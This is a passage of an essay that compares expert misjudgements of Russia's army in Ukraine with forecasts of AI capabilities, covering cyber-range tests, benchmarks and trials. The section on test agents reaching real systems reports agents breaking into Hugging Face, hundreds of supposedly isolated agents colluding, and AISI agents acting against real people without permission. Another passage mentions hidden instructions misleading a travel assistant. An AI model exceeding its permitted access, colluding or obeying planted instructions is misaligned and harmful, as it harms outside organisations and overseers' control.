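When an AI model does badly on a test, researchers also have to ask whether it lacks the ability or the elicitation was poor. A clear example comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over.

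In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. In general, each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. If this continued, Opus 4.6 would complete about 22 steps with a billion tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps with 100 million, so the number of steps alone would not show whether a result came from a better model or a bigger budget.

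Forecasters can also draw the wrong conclusion from where a model fails. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

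As with the invasion, it can be hard to separate skill from planning. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's tests cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks security skills or because it cannot keep to a plan through a long attack. The difference hardly matters if the model has to work alone, but if a skilled person can do the planning, a model with good technical skills may be much more dangerous than its score suggests.

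Nobody can rerun the invasion with three lines of advance, but a laboratory can give the same model more tokens or better tools and measure the difference. Until someone does this, a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

How hard a tester should try to get the best performance from a model depends on what the test is meant to forecast. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help criminals should look for the best set-up, because determined criminals will do the same. An employer who wants to know what the model is worth should test it with the budget and skills that the staff have, just as a forecast of the attack on Kyiv had to use Russia's actual plan.

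### The cyberattack on Ukraine

Many commentators expected Russia to open the war with a massive cyberattack. Some of the forecasts that Cohen and O'Brien collected were that it would paralyse Ukraine's government and armed forces. According to Strachan, the attack came in the early hours of 24 February, but Ukraine's defences withstood it. Both sides have since used cyber operations mainly to support ordinary fighting.

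Shortly before the invasion, two analysts quoted by Renz warned that headlines about "impending cyber doom" exaggerated Russia's abilities and distracted from the military threat. Renz notes that past Russian operations had given little reason to expect a decisive cyberattack. In this case, Russia's record against Ukraine was a better guide than its reputation.

### Test networks without defenders

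AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. In 6 of 10 attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview took over the range "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. But AISI says its evidence does not show how models will perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

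Even fairly weak defences could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5% risk that someone notices the attack and stops it. The chance of completing every step undetected is then 0.95³², or 19%. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the undefended network would succeed in about 12%. If the risk is 10% per step, it would succeed in only 2%. These risks are invented, and a model might learn to act less conspicuously if setting off alarms counted against it.

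### Mythos Preview and real software

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

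Its advantage in finding unknown flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws with almost any good model. The increase therefore reflects both extra searching and the model's ability, and Epoch AI could not separate the two effects.

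Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder target because its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Success on code that nobody has examined closely is weaker evidence of a model's ability, much as Crimea was weak evidence of the Russian army's strength. Curl is also an imperfect test, since it may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were real and that organisations would need to repair flaws much faster if those abilities became widely available.

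Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. As with the two armies, the risk depends largely on how attackers' abilities compare with defenders', so a forecaster who measures only how fast attackers improve is again leaving out the other side.

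### The alarm over PHP

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared mass attacks on the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. Organisations around the world hurried to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

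By 26 October there were confirmed attacks but no reports of mass success, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls from a list of 240 targets and attributed the campaign to a Chinese group. The intruders concentrated on two of the firewalls, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

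Most of the attacks that Dream found took place on 23 and 24 October, before the reports that mass attacks had not materialised. The early lack of reported attacks was weak evidence of safety, because victims and investigators need time to notice an intrusion. Still, 24 firewalls and six other cases are far short of the feared wave of attacks. The risk has not entirely passed. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw on 23 November. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still had a headline questioning whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

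Nobody can answer that question from the outcome alone. The fear may have been exaggerated, especially since experts expected most attackers would have to adapt their methods to each target. Or it may have been justified, and may look exaggerated now only because it led people to install the fixes, which prevented the attacks.

Some analysts defended their Ukraine forecasts in a similar way, arguing that American warnings had allowed the Ukrainians to prepare, for instance by dispersing their aircraft. Cohen and O'Brien answer that the experts knew about the warnings before the invasion and did not change their predictions. A forecaster who knows that the defenders have been warned should account for their response.

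Dream's figures also show a limit to the comparison with an invasion. The intruders succeeded against only one target in ten, which would be a terrible record for an army that had to take a particular city. That rate was enough for the intruders because they could try many targets and concentrate on the most valuable ones they breached. Good average defences therefore protect a large collection of computers less well than they protect a country's capital.

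### When test agents reached real systems

Two incidents in July 2026 showed that models could attack real networks as well as simulated ones. In one, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined the break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

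The other incident happened at AISI. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, so the agents were less restricted than in ordinary use.

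These cases and the four break-ins by Claude models show that success on a test range has some bearing on real targets. They do not show how often such attacks would succeed, because there is no count of the real systems that agents tried and failed to enter. The number of agents involved at Hugging Face also makes it hard to infer what one agent could do alone. In AISI's case, human defenders noticed the activity, and AISI's test ranges do not include such defenders.

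Russia's successes in Crimea and Syria led analysts to expect too much of its army in harder conditions. With AI, someone who dismissed the range results because the networks were undefended would have expected too little. The lack of defenders is a good reason to be uncertain whether real attacks would succeed, but not to assume they will fail.

### Uses without an opponent

Many uses of AI, such as weather forecasting, mathematics and the conversion of Bun, have no opponent trying to make them fail. Someone judging how well AI will do such work does not have to predict how an enemy will respond, so this part of the Russian failure does not apply.

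The conditions can still change. A weather model may do worse on a storm unlike any in its training records, and a model that reads hospital scans may do worse when the hospital buys a new scanner. But nobody chooses these changes to defeat the model. If the new cases are mostly like the old ones, its average accuracy remains a reasonable guide to how well it will do.

An opponent can make a model's average test score almost useless. Suppose a bank's model catches 99% of fraudulent payments in a test. If criminals discover what the other 1% have in common, they can make all their payments that way, and the model may catch almost none. Spam filters and network security systems have the same problem, as does software that screens job applications, if applicants can tailor their applications to it.

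Some AI systems face an opponent only after they have been tested. An assistant that books travel may work well on ordinary web pages until a dishonest seller hides misleading instructions in one. Before relying on the assistant's test score, a forecaster should ask who can influence what it reads and whether they would gain from its mistakes.

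## Why experts agreed, and what might correct them

Most of the prominent forecasts expected too much of Russia. If analysts had judged the Russian and Ukrainian armies independently, some would have expected too little, and their errors would have partly cancelled out. Cohen and O'Brien hold the experts responsible in a September 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, thinks such critics blame the wrong people. AI forecasters work under some of the same pressures as the military analysts, though they disagree with one another far more openly.

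### A small community of analysts

Cohen and O'Brien estimate that 10 to 20 analysts dominated public discussion of the two armies. Journalists quoted them constantly, and governments asked them for briefings. Most had degrees in political science and had spent nearly their whole careers in think tanks. Few had been soldiers, and almost none specialised in Ukraine. The field had shrunk after the Cold War, so careers depended on the support of a few leading figures, and analysts regularly cited one another with approval. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the research and had little reason to welcome findings that made Russia look weak. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" to describe how members of such a group can come to value agreement, keep their doubts to themselves and dismiss outsiders.

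The analysts also rarely explained how they reached their conclusions. They variously cited Russia's numbers, troop quality, doctrine and experience in Syria, and Ukraine's political weakness, yet nearly always came to the same view. Agreement between different kinds of evidence normally makes a conclusion more trustworthy, but Cohen and O'Brien suspect that these analysts picked evidence to illustrate a view they already held.

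Shared habits reduce the value of asking more people. Suppose *n* analysts are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average forecast is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent analysts. If *ρ* is 0.5, 20 analysts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 2.0. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a long list of matching forecasts can clearly contain very little information.

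The argument about money is weaker. Cohen and O'Brien do not compare Pentagon-funded forecasts with others. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants the United States to intervene less abroad, had no reason to promote military spending, but people there also thought conventional aid to Ukraine would be fruitless.

### Excuses for a failed forecast

In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described the excuses experts make when their predictions fail. Cohen and O'Brien found several of them in the debate over Ukraine. Analysts blamed an outside shock when they said American warnings had let Ukraine prepare. They claimed to have "made the right mistake" when they said Putin had spoiled a good plan.

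Another excuse is "I was almost right". On the first day of the invasion, Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel Airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv. Ukrainian national guardsmen and then regular units held them off for a day, and the fighting had damaged the airport by the time the Russians took it. Some analysts argue that without this delay Russian columns could have quickly entered the capital and toppled the government. Cohen and O'Brien reply that the columns would still have had to fight through a hostile city full of armed civilians. They add that luck could also have favoured Ukraine, for instance if more of its troops had been at Hostomel. Even if the airport was decisive and the fight for it could have gone either way, forecasters should have put Russia's chances near 50%, not 90%.

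Other analysts said that war is too uncertain to predict, or that an unlikely outcome had happened. Cohen and O'Brien answer that people who believed this should have sounded less certain beforehand. This is a fair test. Unlike someone who gave no probability and expressed no doubt, someone who gave Kyiv a 10% chance of holding out had allowed for being wrong, and others can judge that person over many forecasts.

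Experts seem to have stayed confident after the failure. In The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), political scientist Peter Rutland describes a January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* poll that asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, but 44 of them rated their own confidence at seven out of ten or higher, and only 15 at four or lower. Rutland thinks analysts have shown little willingness to admit their mistakes. But Cohen says most have admitted that they overestimated Russian competence and underestimated Ukraine's will to fight, in an interview that appeared in the National Institute for Public Policy's *An Interview with ADM Charles Richard, USN (Ret.)* (2024).

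### How Cohen and O'Brien chose their sources

The study draws on 181 sources. Its appendix lists 117 from 26 think tanks and research centres, including 48 from two London institutions, RUSI and Chatham House. The other 64 came from 19 newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and journals. The appendix lists nothing from CNA, Kofman's employer, although Cohen and O'Brien name it as one of the main institutions where the analysts they criticise are based. CNA's analysts may still appear in the sample through the media sources.

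Cohen and O'Brien's method is hard to check, which is also their complaint about the analysts. They say that they focused on major outlets and acknowledged experts, but they give no exact rule for including a source, and they do not count how many of the 181 sources predicted a quick victory. They usually quote "one analyst" without a name, so a reader cannot tell whether ten quotations come from ten people or from two. The collection runs until 30 April 2022, nine weeks into the war, so some of the sources are not pre-war forecasts.

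Quotations in the media are a particularly doubtful sample of expert opinion, because reporters prefer a clear prediction to a hesitant one. If half of all experts expected a quick victory and reporters were three times as likely to quote them as the others, that half would supply three quarters of the quotations. These quotations show what the public and politicians heard, and Cohen and O'Brien are partly concerned with that influence. They are much weaker evidence of what experts as a group believed.

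Cohen also told the National Institute for Public Policy that the two of them had been "early optimists" about Ukraine. Rutland reports that critics accuse the pair of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. Neither point refutes the study, but people who were right about one war have an incentive to credit their own good judgment, and a single correct forecast is little evidence of good judgment.

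*Caught off guard* (Michaels, 2024), a study of experts in Germany, used a stricter time limit. It covers only what selected researchers published between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, so hindsight could not affect their work. Michaels judged their warnings of an attack timely, accurate and convincing, although whether Russia would attack is a different question from how well it would fight. Michaels also found that German politicians had shown little interest in the warnings, which suggests that better analysis achieves little if people in power don't want it.

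### Renz's defence of the specialists

Renz made a similar argument in 2023, in reply to articles Cohen and O'Brien had written the year before. Renz argued that politicians and pundits created the image of an unbeatable Russia after largely ignoring the country for two decades. In January 2014, NATO's defence college held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Russia seized Crimea within weeks, and Western opinion went from dismissing Russia to overestimating it.

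Specialists warned against this swing. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote in 2016 that "now overestimation is the greater danger". A year later Keir Giles, a British expert, described the Russian forces as "neither invincible nor still broken and incapable". In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan concedes that academic specialists had more nuanced findings, which made little impact.

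Renz also denies that specialists agreed on a quick victory, and says that none of them confidently predicted one within days or weeks. Shortly before the war, Giles thought a full-scale invasion might be "beyond reach" for Russia. Others expected trouble with supplies, command, morale and Ukrainian resistance. Until January 2022, the Institute for the Study of War considered a full invasion unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm.

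Cohen and O'Brien quote forecasts that are hard to reconcile with this. An article that CSIS itself published in November 2021 said that Russian forces would probably "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours" if they invaded. A RUSI paper said most assessments implied that Russia could surround Kyiv within days in an all-out assault. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a specialist. Renz includes only people who know Russian and have a record of research on Russia's military, in most cases from before 2014, while Cohen and O'Brien include anyone whom others treated as an expert. Both sides give selected examples rather than a count, so neither has shown how common each view was.

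Both sides can find support in Kofman's articles from early 2022. He wrote that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine, but doubted that it could achieve lasting political gains and warned that a war's end would be hard to predict. Many of the doubts Renz cites are of this kind. They do not show that specialists had judged the opening battle correctly, because a person could expect both the fall of Kyiv within a week and a ruinous occupation afterward.

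### Why politicians prefer worst cases

Renz argues that politicians had reasons to favour evidence of Russian strength. After long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, many feared that Western forces were no longer ready to fight a major power, and a formidable Russia supported the case for spending more. NATO told Ukraine that leadership and fighting corruption were the key to a capable army, but Western governments did not judge Russia by the same standard.

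Planners can also have good reason to use high estimates of an enemy's strength. Suppose that underestimating it does four times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount. The estimate that does the least harm on average is then the 80th percentile, the level that the enemy's true strength has a 20% chance of exceeding. A NATO planner could sensibly prepare for a Russian army of that strength. But the same estimate could mislead a government deciding whether to arm Ukraine. For that government, overestimating Russia could be the worse mistake, because it might withhold weapons that would have made a difference.

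Renz doubts that better analysis would have produced a correct forecast, since chance and the enemy's decisions affect every war. The political scientist Richard Betts warned in 1978 that better procedures would not prevent intelligence failures, and that believing they would could lead to overconfidence. These are strong arguments against expecting certainty, but they do not excuse a forecast of 90%, because someone who thought the war unpredictable would have chosen a figure closer to 50%.

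### What AI forecasters gain from their estimates

AI companies, research institutes, safety groups and bloggers all publish forecasts of AI progress, and many of them have something to gain from what they predict. A company that predicts rapid progress may attract investors and staff, but it may prefer low estimates of its models' dangers, since high ones make regulation more likely. Safety groups can raise money more easily if donors think dangerous systems are close. Sceptics can win readers by contradicting the companies.

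Good Judgment sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, summarised a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is very different from the summary, and that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI. The company may be right, but it has an obvious financial interest in the argument.

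Funding can also come from several interested parties at once. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the researchers' supporters in its acknowledgments, along with Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which fund AI safety work.

These incentives do not determine which way forecasts err. If companies and safety groups had pushed everyone towards high estimates, forecasts of benchmark scores should have been too high, but most records, including the one Epoch AI helped review, show that they were more often too low. A forecaster's motive is a reason to check the forecast, but only checking can show whether it is wrong.

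### How widely AI forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation. If variation means variance, a typical expert's range is only about 71% (the square root of one half) as wide as the whole panel's. Someone who consults a single expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert is honest about their uncertainty.

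One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 50% for 2030 and even more widely, from 30% to 81%, for 2040. The most optimistic tenth gave at least 95% for 2040, and the most pessimistic tenth gave 10% or less.

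Open disagreement makes a false consensus like the one over Ukraine less likely, but it does not prevent a shared error. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. If those leaders turn out to be right, most of the panel will have been too cautious.

### Outsiders

Cohen and O'Brien recommend that governments and journalists ask historians, soldiers and Ukraine specialists to criticise the experts' conclusions. Some of the commentators most optimistic about Ukraine's chances had advised or trained its army. They could have corrected the experts' neglect of Ukraine, and a military historian might have asked whether Russia had enough soldiers for such a long front.

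General knowledge of past wars would also have encouraged caution. Rutland cites Richard Ned Lebow of King's College London, who found that countries lost 80% of the wars they started after 1945. This figure is weak evidence about whether Kyiv would fall, because a country can take a capital quickly and still lose the war, as the Americans' difficulties after reaching Baghdad suggest.

Outsiders cannot be relied on to correct the experts. Cohen and O'Brien do not count how many outsiders were wrong, and Metaculus users, most of them outsiders, reached 90% on the first day. People who depend on specialists for their facts are likely to repeat the specialists' mistakes.

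Debate between experts and generalists may not settle much either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that Tetlock worked on, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all AI specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

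Outsiders are better at finding definite mistakes. The blogger titotal explained an error in how LEAP's first report presented a question that asked people to predict others' judgments. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected both the report and the post. Outside evaluators who have agreements with AI companies could catch similar errors in unpublished tests.

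### Scored predictions

Cohen and O'Brien also want outsiders to "keep book" on analysts and confront them with their errors. This exposes overconfidence only if there are enough predictions, because nobody could tell an overconfident forecaster from an accurate one after a single prediction. Twenty predictions would be fairly good evidence. A forecaster who says 90% but is right 70% of the time will get about 14 of them right, while one who is right 90% of the time has only about a 1% chance of doing that badly.

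The 20 predictions also have to be independent, which forecasts about a single war are not. Military analysts could build a record by predicting smaller things, such as how many flights a day an air force will make in its next operation. AI forecasters can do this more easily because new models appear every few months. They can also answer the same question again, which shows whether they change their minds as evidence arrives. LEAP's members did this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which revisits a question from summer 2025.

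Some forecasts cannot be scored in time to be useful. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute also asked about losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Those answers can be scored sooner, but someone who predicts cybercrime well may have no special insight into catastrophes.

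### Stated methods

If analysts had written down how they got from troop numbers to a prediction of quick victory, a critic could have replaced Russia's 900,000 active troops with the 175,000 at the border and seen how much the prediction changed. Cohen and O'Brien think that stating the criteria would have started an argument about them, which might have exposed the weak assumptions. They do not want everyone to use the same method.

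Published AI scores have the same defect. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt or the model's settings. When a developer and an outsider had both reported the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none.

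For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Stating the method would help explain such differences but would not show whether the benchmark measures anything useful.

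### The American review of "will to fight"

In spring 2022, the American intelligence agencies began to review how they judge foreign armies. Lillis and Bertrand, in *US intelligence community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings*, describe pressure from senators over two mistakes within a year. The agencies had expected too little of Ukraine's army and too much of Afghanistan's. Raising every estimate of a partner's will to fight would have improved the forecast for Ukraine but worsened the one for Afghanistan.

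Haines promised a review of "will to fight" and "capacity to fight", according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. Early on, James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence who had talked to the review's working group, said its members were "not having a lot of success". In the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*, Clapper recommends that agencies attach heavy caveats to forecasts of will to fight.

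By November 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency had a method for assessing a military's will to fight. Breaking Defense's *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed ‘will to fight’ analysis* (2024) reports that the agency had applied it to several militaries, including China's. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, gave no conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works.

A good method of assessing will to fight might predict that an army will collapse, or that it will resist much longer than its equipment suggests, but it would not reveal a shortage of trucks or infantry. Kruse said the agencies had also misjudged the Russian army's equipment, training and information sharing. Berrier had denied that any formal assessment found Ukrainians unwilling to fight. If that is right, the new method addresses only part of what went wrong.

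### Whether benchmarks measure different abilities

AI researchers can test their measures more directly, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, found that benchmark designers often neglect to do so. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. The review warns that policymakers as well as scientists can be misled when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, and it includes a checklist for designers.

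Desai and colleagues looked for such weak links by comparing how benchmarks rank the same models. Two tests of one ability should produce similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should produce less similar ones. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because the scores barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format.

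They also predicted whether a model would get each question right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. The table shows how much the separate scores improved the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. A small gain means the two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate scores, in percentage points |
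|---|---|
| Same capability | 1.2 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 1.1 |
| Same aspect of safety | 3.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | 6.2 |

Desai and colleagues found that scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly as scores on two benchmarks of the same capability. High scores on ten capability benchmarks may therefore be nearly the same evidence repeated ten times. Russia's leads in tanks, troops and aircraft likewise largely reflected its size. But Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on almost everything, so reasoning and knowledge could still differ in ways their analysis missed.

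The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on different tests of bias or refusal were often barely related, and some were reversed. Bias may be several different things, but then a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another. The scoring method was also about twice as strong a predictor as the subject of whether two benchmarks would agree.

The bias benchmark BBQ seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so what looks like less bias may partly be better reasoning.

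The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. The experiment took about 1,050 hours on one type of advanced AI chip, a modest amount of computing for a large developer. But benchmarks can give perfectly consistent results and still fail to predict how useful a model will be.

### Randomised trials

To measure usefulness, researchers can give an AI system to randomly chosen people, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. The trial of medical advice did this and found a problem that exam scores had not revealed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such studies, covering what a trial measures, whether AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, how strong the statistics are and whether others can repeat the work.

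A common danger is that people in the control group use AI anyway. If a share *a* of the AI group and a share *b* of the control group use it, and the true benefit to each user is *E*, the trial will measure

(*a* − *b*)*E*

Suppose AI really saves each user 60 minutes, but only 90% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group secretly use it too. The trial will find a saving of 36 minutes. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, it will get harder to find people who don't use it, and careless trials will increasingly make it look less useful than it is.

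The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence than is standard. For a new claim, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance alone should be below 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial then needs about 70% more participants. The stricter threshold would catch more false alarms, but the extra participants make trials slower and more expensive.

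Even a well-run trial tests one version of a model, on particular tasks, with particular people. Under the guidelines, researchers should keep the model from changing during the study, because otherwise they wouldn't know what they had measured. The developer may release a better model in the meantime, so the trial's results can be correct for a model that few people still use.

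## Errors in the other direction, and the speed of change

A sound trial of an AI model, like a sound judgment of an army, can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Western opinion of Russia's forces reversed twice between 2014 and 2022. Each time, people generalized from the latest operation, and later operations went differently.

### From dismissal to mockery

NATO's defence college dismissed Russia weeks before the seizure of Crimea, overlooking the reforms Russia had begun in 2008 and its willingness to use force where it expected little resistance. After Crimea and Syria, many politicians and commentators made the opposite mistake and thought Russia's army could conquer a large country.

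Opinion of Russia's army reversed again within weeks of the invasion. The Economist, which had admired the reformed army in 2020, was calling the army's state woeful by spring 2022. On 2 June 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said in Helsinki that many people now saw Russia's army, supposedly the second-strongest in the world, as "the second-strongest in Ukraine".

Much of the criticism was fair, but what failed at Kyiv was one badly planned attack by an army at peacetime strength. That was weak evidence of how the same army would defend a prepared line after its government called up more soldiers.

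### Ukraine's offensive in 2023

Days after Blinken's speech, Ukraine began a large offensive in the south, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the land route from Russia to Crimea. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told the BBC that he expected the offensive to be very impressive, but an American intelligence assessment that leaked in April had predicted only modest gains.

Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed, although the Russians suffered significant losses over its four months. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, explains that the Russian force was effectively broken by autumn 2022. When Ukraine attacked near Kharkiv that September, some of the Russian units there had only 25–40% of their soldiers. Russia then called up about 300,000 people, and its infantry battalions grew back to an average of 500 soldiers, roughly double the 230 to 280 that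 many had at the start of the war. Judgments of the 2023 defenders based on the battalions of early 2022 were therefore out of date.

The new soldiers did much less for Russia's ability to attack. The Russian army trains most of its recruits in their units, but many of the officers who would have trained them were already at the front or had replaced casualties there. Holding a defensive line also takes less training than coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery on the move. As Biddle had argued, an army can be good at defence and bad at attack. In 2022, forecasters had overrated Russia's attack because of its equipment. The failure of that attack then led optimists in 2023 to underrate Russia's defence.

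Kofman also found that Russian troops had improved their use of drones and electronic jamming, and that small units coordinated their weapons better. Larger formations still could not manoeuvre together. Russia had more soldiers, equipment and ammunition than Ukraine, but it gained ground slowly, with heavy losses, and never achieved a major breakthrough. An analyst who had gone back to counting resources would therefore have overrated Russia's attacks again.

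Kofman thinks 2023 is a better guide than 2022 to how Russia would fight another long war, because by then its army had mobilised and adjusted to the surprises it met early on. A small country that could lose its capital in the first week might still learn more from 2022.

### Slow gains, then a net loss

By October 2025, the Russian army had changed again. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) describes an army that had given up battalion tactical groups and adapted to a war of fixed positions. Its soldiers looked for weak points in the Ukrainian line and advanced in small, dispersed groups. This let poorly trained troops take ground slowly, with heavy casualties, but the army could probably no longer carry out fast, large-scale mechanised operations.

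ISW warned Western analysts against two opposite mistakes. One was to judge Russia by the capabilities it had aimed for before 2022. The other was to assume that an army unable to manoeuvre against Ukraine's very effective forces could not threaten NATO.

Parts of this description were out of date within eight months. ISW had written that Russia seemed to consider its losses sustainable and counted on slow advances that Ukraine could not reverse. But CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, with figures up to June 2026, estimates that Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month (killed, wounded or missing) and recruiting only about 27,000. In April and May 2026, Russian forces lost about 400 square kilometres more than they captured, their first monthly net losses since August 2024. At the 2025 pace of 5.5 square miles (14.2 square kilometres) a day, they would have gained about 870 square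 kilometres in those two months.

Russia's net loss was about 0.3% of the territory it held, too little to show that its army was collapsing. Ukraine's most successful counterattack of the period advanced only about 90 metres a day, no faster than Russia's best offensive. The army is also shrinking more slowly than the gap between casualties and recruits suggests, since some of the wounded return to duty.

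Russia's results could have worsened even if its army had stayed the same. CSIS estimates that for much of the war Russia suffered two or three casualties for every Ukrainian one, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026. It attributes the increase largely to Ukraine's drones, some of which use AI to recognise targets. An army's effectiveness depends on its opponent, so an estimate of it can go out of date when either army changes.

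### A slowdown that may have disappeared

Early in 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

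The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts were wrong too, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

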